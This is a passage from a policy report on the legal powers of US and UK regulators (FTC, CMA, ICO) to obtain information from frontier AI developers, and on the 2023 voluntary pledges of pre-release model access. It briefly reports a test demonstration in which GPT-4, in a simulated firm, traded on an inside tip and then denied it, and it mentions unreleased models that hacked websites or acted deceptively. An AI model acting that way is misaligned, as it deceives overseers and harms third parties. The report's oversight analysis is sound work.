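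Cruz's free speech argument was more serious. He objected to questions about bias, disinformation and the filtering of user prompts and model outputs because he feared that the FTC would use them to police lawful speech. OpenAI could have answered a question about disinformation without changing ChatGPT's output, but an investigation can put pressure on a company even if the agency never brings a case.

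Later cases show that judges may take such an argument seriously. The FTC's litigation report lists suits by the American Academy of Pediatrics, the Endocrine Society and the Disinformation Index, which all claimed that FTC demands violated their First and Fourth Amendment rights. In May 2026 a court partly granted the Endocrine Society's request for a preliminary injunction. The FTC withdrew all three demands between April and June. OpenAI would have had a weaker claim against questions about its data leak or advertising than against questions about its handling of disinformation, so a judge might have removed some questions and enforced the rest.

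Cruz objected to the items on "harms of representation" and "disinformation" from the GPT-4 system card, but not to those on weapons or cybersecurity. A demand that concentrated on weapons and cybersecurity would have avoided much of his free speech argument. It would also have been further from the consumer harms the FTC usually investigates, and so easier to challenge as outside its authority.

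Cruz also accused the FTC of making OpenAI "snitch" on users who had got around ChatGPT's filters. Section 20 has no exception for customer information, but a company can ask FTC staff to let it remove names or describe attacks in general terms. He also asked who had signed the demand and whether the commissioners had voted on it. The law required a commissioner's signature and a resolution covering the investigation, but not a separate vote on each demand.

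### The resolution of November 2023

On 21 November 2023 the commissioners approved a resolution that made it easier for staff to obtain CIDs in investigations involving AI. The resolution lasts for ten years and covers products and services that use AI, or claim to use or detect it.

Before the AI resolution, staff who wanted to question an AI developer needed a new resolution for that investigation or an existing one that covered the suspected conduct, such as a resolution on privacy. Afterwards, they could rely on the AI resolution and ask a single commissioner to sign the demand, which could save time at the start of an investigation. The resolution did not change the "reason to believe" standard, the meaning of unfair or deceptive, or the company's rights to petition and go to court. It also came too late for staff to use in questioning developers before the end of October.

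### An investigation without a published outcome

By early December 2026, no complaint, settlement or closing letter from the 2023 investigation was publicly known. In October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, another advocacy group, was still asking the FTC to investigate OpenAI and seek an injunction (*In re OpenAI*, 2024). The FTC's June 2026 report listed only one enforcement proceeding, against Match Group, so the agency was not then in court to make OpenAI answer the 2023 demand.

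The FTC may have closed the case without announcing it. Senior staff can close some investigations themselves, and the agency does not always publish its reasons. Under its rules, a company that receives no written communication from staff for 12 months can stop preserving documents for the investigation, even if it has not been told the case is over. OpenAI probably supplied at least some of the information, given Altman's promise to cooperate, but outsiders do not know what it contained or whether it changed anything the company did.

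The FTC returned to the subject in October 2026, when it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of a consumer protection investigation begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered the safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source cited in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations, which section 20 allows even if the FTC does not suspect them of anything.

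These demands dealt much more directly with frontier safety than the 2023 demand did. They followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. An unreleased model that attacks someone else's website can cause harm before any customer uses it, so the FTC has a better reason to ask about it. In early 2023 the agency knew of no comparable incident involving GPT-4.

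On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An executive testifying under oath can explain why a company released a model despite a warning, or what its staff knew about a danger but never wrote down. FTC staff could have used the same power in 2023 to question OpenAI's testers about GPT-4, but they would still have relied on the testers' experience of the model rather than their own.

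## Using UK competition law and other UK information powers

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the closest British equivalent of the FTC, enforces competition law and much of consumer law. In 2023 it could already make companies hand over documents and answer questions, but only after opening a formal case, which the FTC did not need to do for its 6(b) studies. The CMA opened no formal case when it reviewed foundation models between May and September 2023, so it depended on the companies' cooperation.

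### The CMA's powers in 2023

Section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002 gives the CMA the general task of gathering information relevant to its work. The CMA can begin a review under this section at any time and publish its findings. The section does not let the CMA compel companies to provide information, so they can decline without penalty.

The CMA can send binding questions about a whole market only after it has published a market study notice or while a market investigation is under way. A market study examines whether a market serves consumers well, requires no suspicion of wrongdoing and must end within a year. A market investigation is a deeper inquiry that normally lasts up to 18 months and requires reasonable grounds to suspect that some feature of the market harms competition. Once either is open, section 174 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* lets the CMA require any person to give evidence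 or produce documents, and any business to supply "estimates, forecasts, returns or other information".

Section 109 gives the CMA almost identical powers in merger cases. Companies have no duty to tell the CMA about a merger, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Duty to make full disclosures under the UK's merger control regime*, so CMA staff also look for deals themselves. They can use section 109 before they begin to examine a merger formally, because the text in force in October 2023, in *Part 3 Mergers* (2023), covers any merger that the CMA might refer for an in-depth inquiry.

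The fourth power, under sections 25 and 26 of the *Competition Act 1998*, lets the CMA demand documents and information, but only once it has reasonable grounds to suspect an anti-competitive agreement or the abuse of a dominant position. It can send the demand to anyone with relevant material, including companies it does not suspect. It can also make a company's current or former staff explain a document, and it can question people connected with the companies under investigation.

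| Power | What the CMA needs first | Reach over companies abroad in 2023 | Maximum fine in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Act, section 5 | Nothing | Can ask anyone | None |
| Enterprise Act, section 174 | A market study notice or a market investigation | Uncertain | £30,000 plus £15,000 a day |
| Enterprise Act, section 109 | An actual or possible merger case | Uncertain | £30,000 plus £15,000 a day |
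| Competition Act, section 26 | Reasonable suspicion of an infringement | Only those with a UK connection, after a February 2023 ruling | £30,000 plus £15,000 a day |

The CMA can impose these fines itself if a company has no reasonable excuse. Better Regulation's *Schedule 11 Markets* (2014) reproduces the penalty clause for section 174, which also covers people who deliberately obstruct or delay. A developer that ignored a notice for a year would have owed up to about £5.5 million. That is far more than the FTC could have collected for an unanswered 6(b) order, but small compared with the $10 billion Microsoft had just invested in OpenAI. Merging companies have a stronger reason to answer, because the CMA can pause its review timetable while it waits for them.

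All three compulsory powers cover documents and information, but none mentions tests, demonstrations or access to a working product. If the CMA had claimed that weights count as documents, it could have used a rule in sections 109 and 174 that lets it demand a "legible and intelligible copy" of information stored in a form people cannot read. For GPT-4, that copy would have been an enormous list of numbers, and an official could have learned nothing about pathogens from it until somebody loaded it onto suitable computers and ran it.

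### Developers based abroad

OpenAI and Anthropic were American companies, and a dispute over car recycling had put in doubt the CMA's power to demand information from companies abroad. In March 2022 the CMA opened an investigation into a suspected cartel among vehicle manufacturers. It sent section 26 notices that covered BMW and Volkswagen's British subsidiaries and their German parents. BMW's British company answered for itself but said it had no access to documents held in Germany. BMW's German parent refused to answer further, and said that helping voluntarily might breach German and EU data protection law. In December 2022 the CMA fined the parent the maximum, £30,000 and then £15,000 a day.

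BMW appealed, Volkswagen sought judicial review, and both won on 8 February 2023. The High Court and the Competition Appeal Tribunal held that "any person" in section 26 meant a person with a connection to UK territory. A British subsidiary had to produce only what it possessed or legally controlled. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in Flaux, Coulson and Green (2024), *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft*, but only on 17 January 2024, after a hearing in November 2023. The February ruling therefore stood for the rest of the period in which officials were seeking access to frontier models.

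Under that ruling, the CMA could have sent a notice to DeepMind, a British company based in London, but might not have obtained documents that only Google held in California. Requiring information from OpenAI would have been harder. OpenAI did not announce a London office until late June 2023, and its lawyers could have argued that selling ChatGPT to British users over the internet was too weak a connection to the UK. The ruling did not decide how far sections 109 and 174 extend, but those sections also refer to "any person", so a developer could have raised the same objection to them.

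Objecting to a notice would have caused a long delay even if the objection failed. The CMA sent BMW a notice on 1 April 2022, and the Court of Appeal took more than 21 months to confirm that the CMA had the power to do so. That is about three times as long as OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it.

Without waiting for the appeal, the government amended a bill then before Parliament to give the CMA express information powers overseas. According to the law firm Ashurst, the February ruling prompted the amendment. McQuail, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* that the resulting provisions cover people abroad who are involved in a competition investigation or a merger, or who have a "UK connection". For merger notices, section 109B of the *Enterprise Act 2002* defines that connection to include carrying on business in the UK, which would probably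 have covered OpenAI once it began charging British customers.

### The review of foundation models

On 4 May 2023 the CMA launched what it called an initial review. It was responding partly to the government's March white paper. The launch document, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), set out three subjects:

- competition in developing foundation models, including whether new companies could get the data, computing power, staff and money they needed;
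- the effect of the models on competition in other markets, such as search and office software;
- consumer protection, especially false or misleading answers.

The CMA also said it would leave some subjects to others, including the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) and wider questions of AI alignment (whether systems reliably do what people intend). It left out data protection, copyright, jobs, and a detailed look at the supply of advanced chips as well. From the start, the review did not cover whether an unreleased model could help with a biological weapon.

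The launch document did not cite a statutory basis for the review, but only section 5 fits. The CMA did not publish a market study notice on foundation models, so it could not use section 174. It did not announce any suspected infringement, and it was not yet examining any AI partnership as a merger. It therefore had no power to send a binding notice for the review. Instead, it planned to send "short information requests" to laboratories, cloud companies, investors, customers and academics, hold meetings, and invite anyone to submit evidence by 2 June.

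This approach was quick, and it suited the CMA, which wanted to understand a new market before deciding whether anything was wrong with it. A market study would have committed the CMA to a statutory timetable and might have made companies more guarded. Companies still had some reason for caution, because the CMA warned that it could use their answers in later competition or consumer cases and share them with other enforcement authorities or regulators. The government's new taskforce on foundation models was neither an enforcement authority nor a regulator, so the CMA would probably have needed a company's consent before passing its confidential answers to the taskforce.

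The CMA published its findings on 18 September, four and a half months after the launch, in a report also called *AI Foundation Models* (2023). It had spoken to more than 70 organisations and individuals, including developers, businesses that used the models, consumer groups and academics.

They told it things that outsiders would have struggled to find out. Only a few developers had secured partnerships with the big cloud companies, and some described such a partnership as "critically important". Others complained that larger companies got priority access to computing power. One company with many users said it had not yet seen diminishing returns from their feedback, which suggests an early lead in customers might help a developer improve its models.

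Most of the figures in the CMA's report came from public sources. The CMA took its list of 160 models from research at Stanford University and the funding totals for start-ups from Crunchbase, a commercial database. It relied on a Wired article for the cost of GPT-4, which put OpenAI's spending at over $100 million. The CMA said it had found no systematic information on users, usage or revenue that would show which models led the market. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had this information for their own products, and the CMA could have required them to supply it if it had opened a market study, though it was uncertain whether that power reached companies abroad.

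On 5 October 2023 Ofcom, the communications regulator, finished its study of cloud computing and referred the market to the CMA for a full investigation. From that date the CMA could send section 174 notices to Amazon, Microsoft and Google about their cloud businesses. It could have asked how much capacity they had promised to AI developers and when, provided the answers helped it judge competition in cloud services.

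### What a competition question can uncover

A competition authority examines who can enter a market, what they need to enter it, and whether a powerful company can keep them out. For foundation models, that means looking at chips, data centres, investment, exclusive contracts and the price of access. The CMA's report therefore covers topics such as the six to nine months a developer might wait for reserved computing power, and the lack of A100s, a leading Nvidia chip, in the three largest cloud companies' British data centres.

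Some of this information would have helped an official concerned with safety. Training a larger model takes more computing power, so a contract for a new supercomputer gives early warning of the next generation of models. A developer's release plans are also commercially important. The CMA could have demanded them in a market study as a "forecast", and if it had done so in January 2023, it might have learned that GPT-4 existed.

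The CMA compared models using scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. For example, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on a set of questions covering 57 subjects. Such scores help show which products compete with each other. They do not show whether a model can fill in the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, but the CMA does not need to know that for a market study.

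The CMA might have obtained some information about safety testing by treating safety as a consumer issue. It had said it would examine whether market incentives led to "accurate and safe foundation models", and a product that injures people is plainly a consumer problem. It might also have asked how much safety testing cost and how long it took, on the ground that small developers could not afford it, or whether pressure from rivals had made companies cut it short. Developers could hardly have answered without describing their tests. But the CMA would have had little reason to demand the detailed results on pathogens, and it had no specialists of its own to interpret them. It had also told the companies at the outset that it would leave such matters to other authorities.

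### The merger inquiries

In early December 2023, the CMA began opening formal cases on AI developers, treating their partnerships with large technology companies as possible mergers. Under UK law, a merger can occur without an outright purchase if one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, or moves from material influence to actual control. The CMA must also show that the target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold, then £70 million, or that the companies together have at least a quarter of the supply of some product or service.

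| Partnership | Comments invited | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 | March 2025 | No jurisdiction: no move to actual control |
| Microsoft and Inflection | April 2024 | September 2024 | Jurisdiction accepted, deal cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | April 2024 | September 2024 | No jurisdiction: turnover and market share too low |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | July 2024 | November 2024 | No jurisdiction: no material influence |

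The CMA opened the first case after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him four days later. Microsoft appeared to have helped bring him back, and the CMA wondered whether it now controlled OpenAI. The CMA's final decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), draws on the companies' submissions, their answers to information requests and their internal documents. It also cites OpenAI's reply to a section 109 notice, dated 17 October 2024. The reply came months before the inquiry formally began. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), dates the formal launch to 4 March 2025, one day before the decision. Section 109 thus allowed the CMA to compel answers from a leading American developer, even though the CMA turned out to have no power to decide the case.

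Those answers concerned the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI. The CMA examined Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion, its rights in OpenAI's technology, and its obligation to build a series of supercomputers that OpenAI had to buy. The published sentence that relies on OpenAI's reply is about those supercomputers, and the CMA removed key words from it at the companies' request. CMA staff, who saw the full version, would have learned a good deal about when OpenAI could train larger models and what it had to share with Microsoft. The published decision does not describe any test of a model for dangerous abilities.

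The CMA found that it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because Microsoft had gained its influence too early. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, when the CMA had seen no reason to investigate a young company that sold nothing in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal becomes public, so by 2023 it would have had jurisdiction only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to actual control, and it found that Microsoft had not. In January 2025, during the inquiry, Microsoft relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which made control harder to show. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

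The CMA had also had an earlier opportunity to ask about unreleased models. On 1 February 2023, six weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft sent the CMA's merger staff a briefing note about its latest agreement with OpenAI. The CMA decided not to investigate, again because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019. If staff had thought otherwise, they could have used section 109 to ask which models Microsoft was going to receive and when. OpenAI could have contested a notice sent to California, but Microsoft would probably have found that harder because it had a large British business.

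The two Anthropic cases failed for different reasons. In the Alphabet case, the CMA found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In the Amazon case, it did not have to decide that question. Amazon had agreed to invest $4 billion, but Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. A developer could therefore be among the world's most important for safety and still do too little business in Britain for merger law to apply.

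Only Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, qualified as a merger. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff, including its founders, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA decided that the team and its know-how amounted to a business that Microsoft had acquired, then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The decision shows that officials were willing to interpret their merger powers broadly, but they still needed a transaction to review. They could not have used those powers to investigate a developer that trained a dangerous model with its own money and released it alone.

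### A power to order tests, from 2025

The bill before Parliament in 2023 also provided for tests and demonstrations. Section 69 of the resulting *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA make a person "obtain or generate information" as well as hand over what already exists. For that purpose, the CMA can order the person to "perform a specified demonstration or test", or to change how they normally treat their users. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and these powers took effect on 1 January 2025.

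The CMA can therefore order a test that a company has never run. No information power clearly allowed this in 2023. The CMA does not have to suspect a breach, and it can use the power on companies other than the very large ones the new regime targets. The information can be inside or outside the UK.

However, the test must be relevant to the CMA's "digital markets functions", which are mainly deciding which companies have "strategic market status" in a digital activity and setting rules for them. Under section 2 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, such a company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA must investigate a company before designating it. The CMA could reasonably order Google to test how often AI-written search answers lead people to other websites, but it would struggle to explain how a test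 on pathogens helps it regulate search.

Under section 69 too, the company runs the tests. CMA officials can insist on watching only if a designated company, or one under investigation for a breach, has failed to comply with an earlier demand. They cannot use that power to enter premises or examine equipment abroad, although they can access information and services there. For OpenAI, this might mean officials watching over a video link as engineers in San Francisco tested ChatGPT.

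Section 79, a less noticed provision, comes nearer to model access. It lets the CMA appoint a "skilled person" to report on a company, or make the company appoint and pay for one. The company must give this expert whatever access to its services, information, equipment and staff the expert reasonably needs, except for equipment, premises and people outside the UK. An expert studying an AI service could presumably ask for an account and run tests independently. But the CMA can use this power only for a company it has designated, is considering for designation or is investigating for a breach, and the report must again serve a digital markets purpose.

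To be designated, a company must also have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion, so it almost certainly fell below both thresholds that year. In April 2024 the CMA said it had not yet chosen its priorities under the new regime. When it designated Google in general search in October 2025, it included Google's AI-written search summaries but left the Gemini assistant out for the time being.

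The Act greatly increased the fines for ignoring a CMA demand. In 2023 the maximum one-off fine was £30,000. The CMA can now fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover, plus up to 5 percent of its daily turnover for each further day it fails to comply. On Microsoft's 2024 revenue of about $245 billion, the one-off fine alone could reach $2.45 billion.

### Personal data and investment screening

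The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, was one of two other British authorities that could have demanded information from an AI developer in 2023. The Commissioner can send an information notice to any organisation that decides how to use personal data or processes it for someone else, and the Data Protection Act 2018 does not require the Commissioner to suspect a breach first. The Act also applies to companies abroad that offer services to people in the UK, so OpenAI's lack of a British office would have mattered less here than under competition law. The maximum fine for ignoring a notice was £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

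The Commissioner's assessment notice is more intrusive. It is used to check whether an organisation complies with data protection law, and it can require the organisation to let officials onto its premises, explain its systems and show them personal data being processed. An inspector could have watched a model answer questions about real people. This was probably the closest any British power came in 2023 to forcing a company to let officials observe a working model. But it did not let the inspector choose questions about pathogens, because these have nothing to do with personal data, and inspecting computers in California would have been difficult in practice.

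In October 2023 the Information Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. The Commissioner provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks before launch, especially those to children. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024. The case shows that a regulator could question how a company had prepared for a release and get it to do more work, although here the work concerned privacy and came after the product was in use.

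The National Security and Investment Act 2021 fits the concern about weapons much better. It lets ministers examine an acquisition that may threaten national security and send information notices to anyone with relevant material, including foreign companies that do business in the UK. If a hostile investor had tried to gain control of DeepMind, officials could have asked what its unreleased models could do. Ministers could also have attached any condition to the deal that they reasonably considered necessary and proportionate to deal with the risk, so in principle they could have required DeepMind to let government scientists test its models.

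Ministers are not known to have used the Act in this way. They would have needed a qualifying change of control or the purchase of a sensitive asset such as software. Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI might have raised the same problem that later stopped the CMA, because Microsoft already had material influence over the company. Training a new model, even a dangerous one, would not have triggered the Act because it is not an acquisition.

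## Asking instead of ordering: the June 2023 promise of priority access to the UK

No British law in 2023 clearly let officials run an unreleased model, so ministers asked the developers for access. In a speech at London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access would help build better evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and help the government understand the technology's opportunities and risks. The government published no fuller version of the promise.

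### How the promise came about

The UK government set up its taskforce on foundation models mainly to build "sovereign" AI capabilities and spread the use of AI through the economy, rather than to test the models. Its press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, describes spending on infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. Ministers promised to put safety first, but largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

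On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed voluntary measures the companies were considering and risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the three executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The joint statement does not mention model access. Two days later Sunak discussed opportunities for growth with Sundar Pichai, who ran Google's parent company, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023).

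Sunak announced the access promise 19 days after the first meeting. No public account explains who proposed it or what the companies asked for in return, but both sides had something to gain. In the same speech, he said Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety and that he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. Access to the leading models would support that ambition, and he could get it without waiting for Parliament.

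The companies gained a say in how a friendly government would test their products, in return for a promise whose details they could still negotiate. They could also learn things from officials that they could not easily find out themselves. Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan later argued that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because it required very sensitive knowledge and could create legal problems for private companies (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

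### What the words committed the companies to

Because the companies promised early "or" priority access, each could choose which to give. Early access most naturally means access before a model's public release, whether by several months or one day. Priority access could mean only that government testers would skip the waiting list for a product already on sale. OpenAI had opened such a list for GPT-4 in March. Hersey (2023), reporting for MLex on the day of the speech, understood that the companies would share "early versions" of new models. An early version can differ from the one released, as the Alignment Research Center had found with GPT-4.

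Sunak said "models" without specifying whether he meant all models, new ones or unreleased ones. The government's preferred term, "frontier AI", would not have made this clear either. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023), published that October, gives as examples the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, three products the public could already use. "Access" could also mean that testers would use an ordinary interface, train the model further or receive the weights.

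The phrase "research and safety purposes" limits what officials could do with a model. It covers a scientist designing a test of whether the model helps with pathogens, but probably not a regulator gathering evidence against the developer or a ministry using the model to answer letters from the public. Sunak's reference to building better evaluations also suggests that the companies had agreed to support research into testing, which is a smaller commitment than submitting every new model for inspection.

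An English court would have been unlikely to enforce the promise. A contract needs reasonably certain terms, an intention to be legally bound and, normally, something of value from each side. Sunak's sentence is too vague to meet the first condition, and nothing in the speech suggests that the companies meant to be bound. The government did not publish a signed text, and it left these points open:

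- which models and which versions of them the companies would provide;
- how long before release the testing would start;
- how deeply testers could examine a model;
- who would see the results, and whether anyone could publish them;
- what a developer had to do if testers found a danger;
- what would follow if a developer refused access.

Tech Monitor asked all three companies how the promised access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying that it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to "collaborating with this effort". Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* cautioned that the promise did not necessarily mean complete access to the models or their code.

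### Depending on the companies under test

A week after the speech, TNW's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) warned that, without an established legal framework, the companies could influence how the government approached the safety of their technology. For example, a developer could delay access to its next model if the taskforce published an embarrassing result about an earlier one.

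The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard related concerns on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. He was talking about large technology companies in general, not the access promise. Baroness Harding pointed out that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society.

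Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom the government appointed in June to chair the taskforce, had ties to the industry. He told the committee that he had owned shares in some AI companies and was selling those that created a conflict of interest, under arrangements agreed with the department's most senior civil servant. He also recruited from the companies whose models he would be testing, since few people elsewhere had worked on frontier models.

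Hogarth answered concerns about dependence by arguing that the existing arrangement was worse. Developers had made an earnest attempt to assess their own models, he said, but they were still "marking their own homework". He was building a team that could assess the models instead, and his advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. This gave the taskforce expertise from outside the companies, but no way to obtain a model that a company wanted to withhold.

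### What the taskforce documented before the summit

When Hogarth arrived in June, the department responsible for the taskforce employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Even with full access, the government could hardly have properly tested Claude 2, which Anthropic released the following month. By mid-September Hogarth had hired ten people with the right background, some of whom had turned down private-sector salaries ten times as high.

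The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), dated 7 September, describes the June promise as one of "deep model access", a stronger phrase than Sunak had used. Most of the report is about people and partnerships. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center team that had tested GPT-4, would help assess risks just beyond the current frontier, and Trail of Bits, a security firm, would study cyber risks. The taskforce was also arranging computing power for fine-tuning and for research into models' internal workings, known as interpretability. Most interpretability research requires the weights or an unusually capable interface, so without the companies' help, researchers could do it only on models whose developers had published the weights.

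Three weeks later the Financial Times reported that officials were still negotiating. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, which relayed the story, said the parties had not settled the extent or technical details of the access in June. Officials wanted to inspect the model weights, among other things (Neowin's *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs*). Anthropic said that sharing them would have "significant security implications" and was exploring access through an interface instead. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) noted that other developers feared exposing trade secrets or becoming targets for cyberattacks.

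The companies' concerns were reasonable, particularly about weights. A person close to the talks told the Financial Times that the companies were not being obstructive and had no button they could "just press". But three and a half months after the announcement, the two sides had not agreed on what access meant.

Ministers described the position more confidently. On 26 October Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Earlier in the speech, he said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. He overlooked outside testers such as ARC Evals, although they had worked at the developers' invitation. If he was right about the government, it had not yet used its privileged access to do any safety testing of its own.

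The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second progress report four days later, on 30 October, and wrote that it had been working with the companies since June "to secure" early and deeper access. Both statements may be true, since the companies could have opened accounts for government researchers while negotiations over deeper access continued. But neither progress report identifies a model that the taskforce had tested, indicates whether such a model was already public, or gives a result.

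The second report does record that the research team had tripled its capacity in seven weeks and that the taskforce now had 11 partner organisations, including Gryphon Scientific, which had already done biosecurity work for developers. The taskforce planned 10-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress for the first day of the summit at Bletchley Park. Apollo Research, one of the partners, contributed a demonstration in which GPT-4, working in a simulated investment firm, traded on an inside tip and then denied having done so. GPT-4 had been public since March, so a researcher could have run the experiment as a paying customer.

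The government's published analysis of AI risk did not depend on special access either. The paper from its science office drew on desk research and consultations with more than 50 experts between April and September (GO-Science, 2023).

In the taskforce's defence, it had few opportunities to test an important new model in these months. It expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024, and it had to build a team before then. The government's account suggests that pre-release testing began after the summit, where companies and governments pledged to work together on it. The AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's work, first reported such tests in early 2024.

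### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Unlike the British promise, these came with a detailed public text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). OpenAI also published the terms itself, in *Moving AI governance forward*.

The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders, including independent experts, red-team new models. The tests would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the control of physical equipment and models' ability to copy themselves. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight. But the third party did not have to be a public body,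 and the text did not stop a developer from choosing its own testers, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4.

The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would set up or join a forum for this and engage with governments "as appropriate". They also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety tests they had run, but could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. An official could therefore expect to read a summary of a company's pathogen tests but had no right to the full results.

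None of this gave the US government access of its own. In the security commitment, the companies even agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it. Anthropic could have cited that commitment when British officials asked about weights two months later.

The scope clause was narrower than the announcement suggested. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet issued the same day, the White House said the companies would test "their AI systems before their release". In the full text, the commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful" than anything already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under that wording, Meta could have released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. Nobody was assigned to decide which model was more powerful.

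The administration changed the clause when more companies joined in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares a new model with the most advanced one the company itself had produced. The change mattered for smaller developers such as Stability AI, which signed in that round. Its next language model might have improved on its earlier ones while remaining far behind GPT-4, in which case only the September wording would have covered it.

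| | UK promise, June 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | One sentence in a speech | Eight detailed commitments |
| Models covered | "Models" | New models more powerful than any released |
| Who would test them | Government researchers, by implication | Company staff and outside experts |
| Government's own access | Promised, with no terms | None |
| Results | Not mentioned | Public reports, without the most dangerous details |
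| Duration | Not mentioned | Until similar regulations take effect |

The promise to Britain was more ambitious than the American commitments, since only the British government was to examine the models itself. But the American commitments were easier to check. Anyone could see if a company released a qualifying model without the safety report it had promised, whereas outsiders would not have known if OpenAI had given the taskforce no access in the summer of 2023.

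### Terms that would let someone check an access agreement

Under the wording of the June 2023 promise, a login provided on the morning of a model's launch might have counted as priority access. A fixed deadline would have made compliance easier to check. Suppose that in August 2022, as OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it had agreed to let named government scientists use every major new model through an interface for at least 30 days before release. GPT-4 was released on 14 March 2023, so access would have been due by 12 February, and anyone who knew the release date and the date access began could have told whether OpenAI had complied.

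The scientists would also have needed to know that the model existed, so a workable agreement would require the developer to notify the government before it starts a large training run or when it finishes one, and again when it sets a release date. The agreement would also need to define a major model by an objective measure, perhaps the computing power used in training, rather than by the developer's opinion.

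The agreement should also specify the version of the model. Developers often adjust a model until shortly before launch, so testers could ask for a nearly final version, a "helpful-only" version, and notice of any later change that might affect their results. They would also need to agree on whether they could fine-tune the model, how many questions they could send and which engineers would help them. Developers can agree to such specific terms if they are willing. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, by October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were giving British and American government testers models, documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

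A full report on a model's help with pathogens might have to stay confidential because publishing it could be dangerous. Officials could still publish the model's name, the dates and kind of access, and whether the company had met the agreed terms. They would need the company's consent to this at the outset, because a developer that is about to miss a deadline has little reason to let officials announce it.

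A voluntary agreement can also say what happens after a bad test result or a refusal, even if it imposes no penalty. For example, it might require the developer to reply to the testers in writing before release, and allow the government to disclose that it had been refused a model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had launched its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to the UK institute beforehand, a first for a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Sunak's sentence specified neither the models nor an end date, so nobody could tell from it whether Anthropic had broken the June 2023 promise.

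## What the promise of access delivered

Sunak's June 2023 promise covered three companies and one government. In November a larger group met at Bletchley Park and made a second pledge about testing models before release. The two pledges involved different companies and commitments, which matters when judging whether anyone broke them.

### The Bletchley pledge of November 2023

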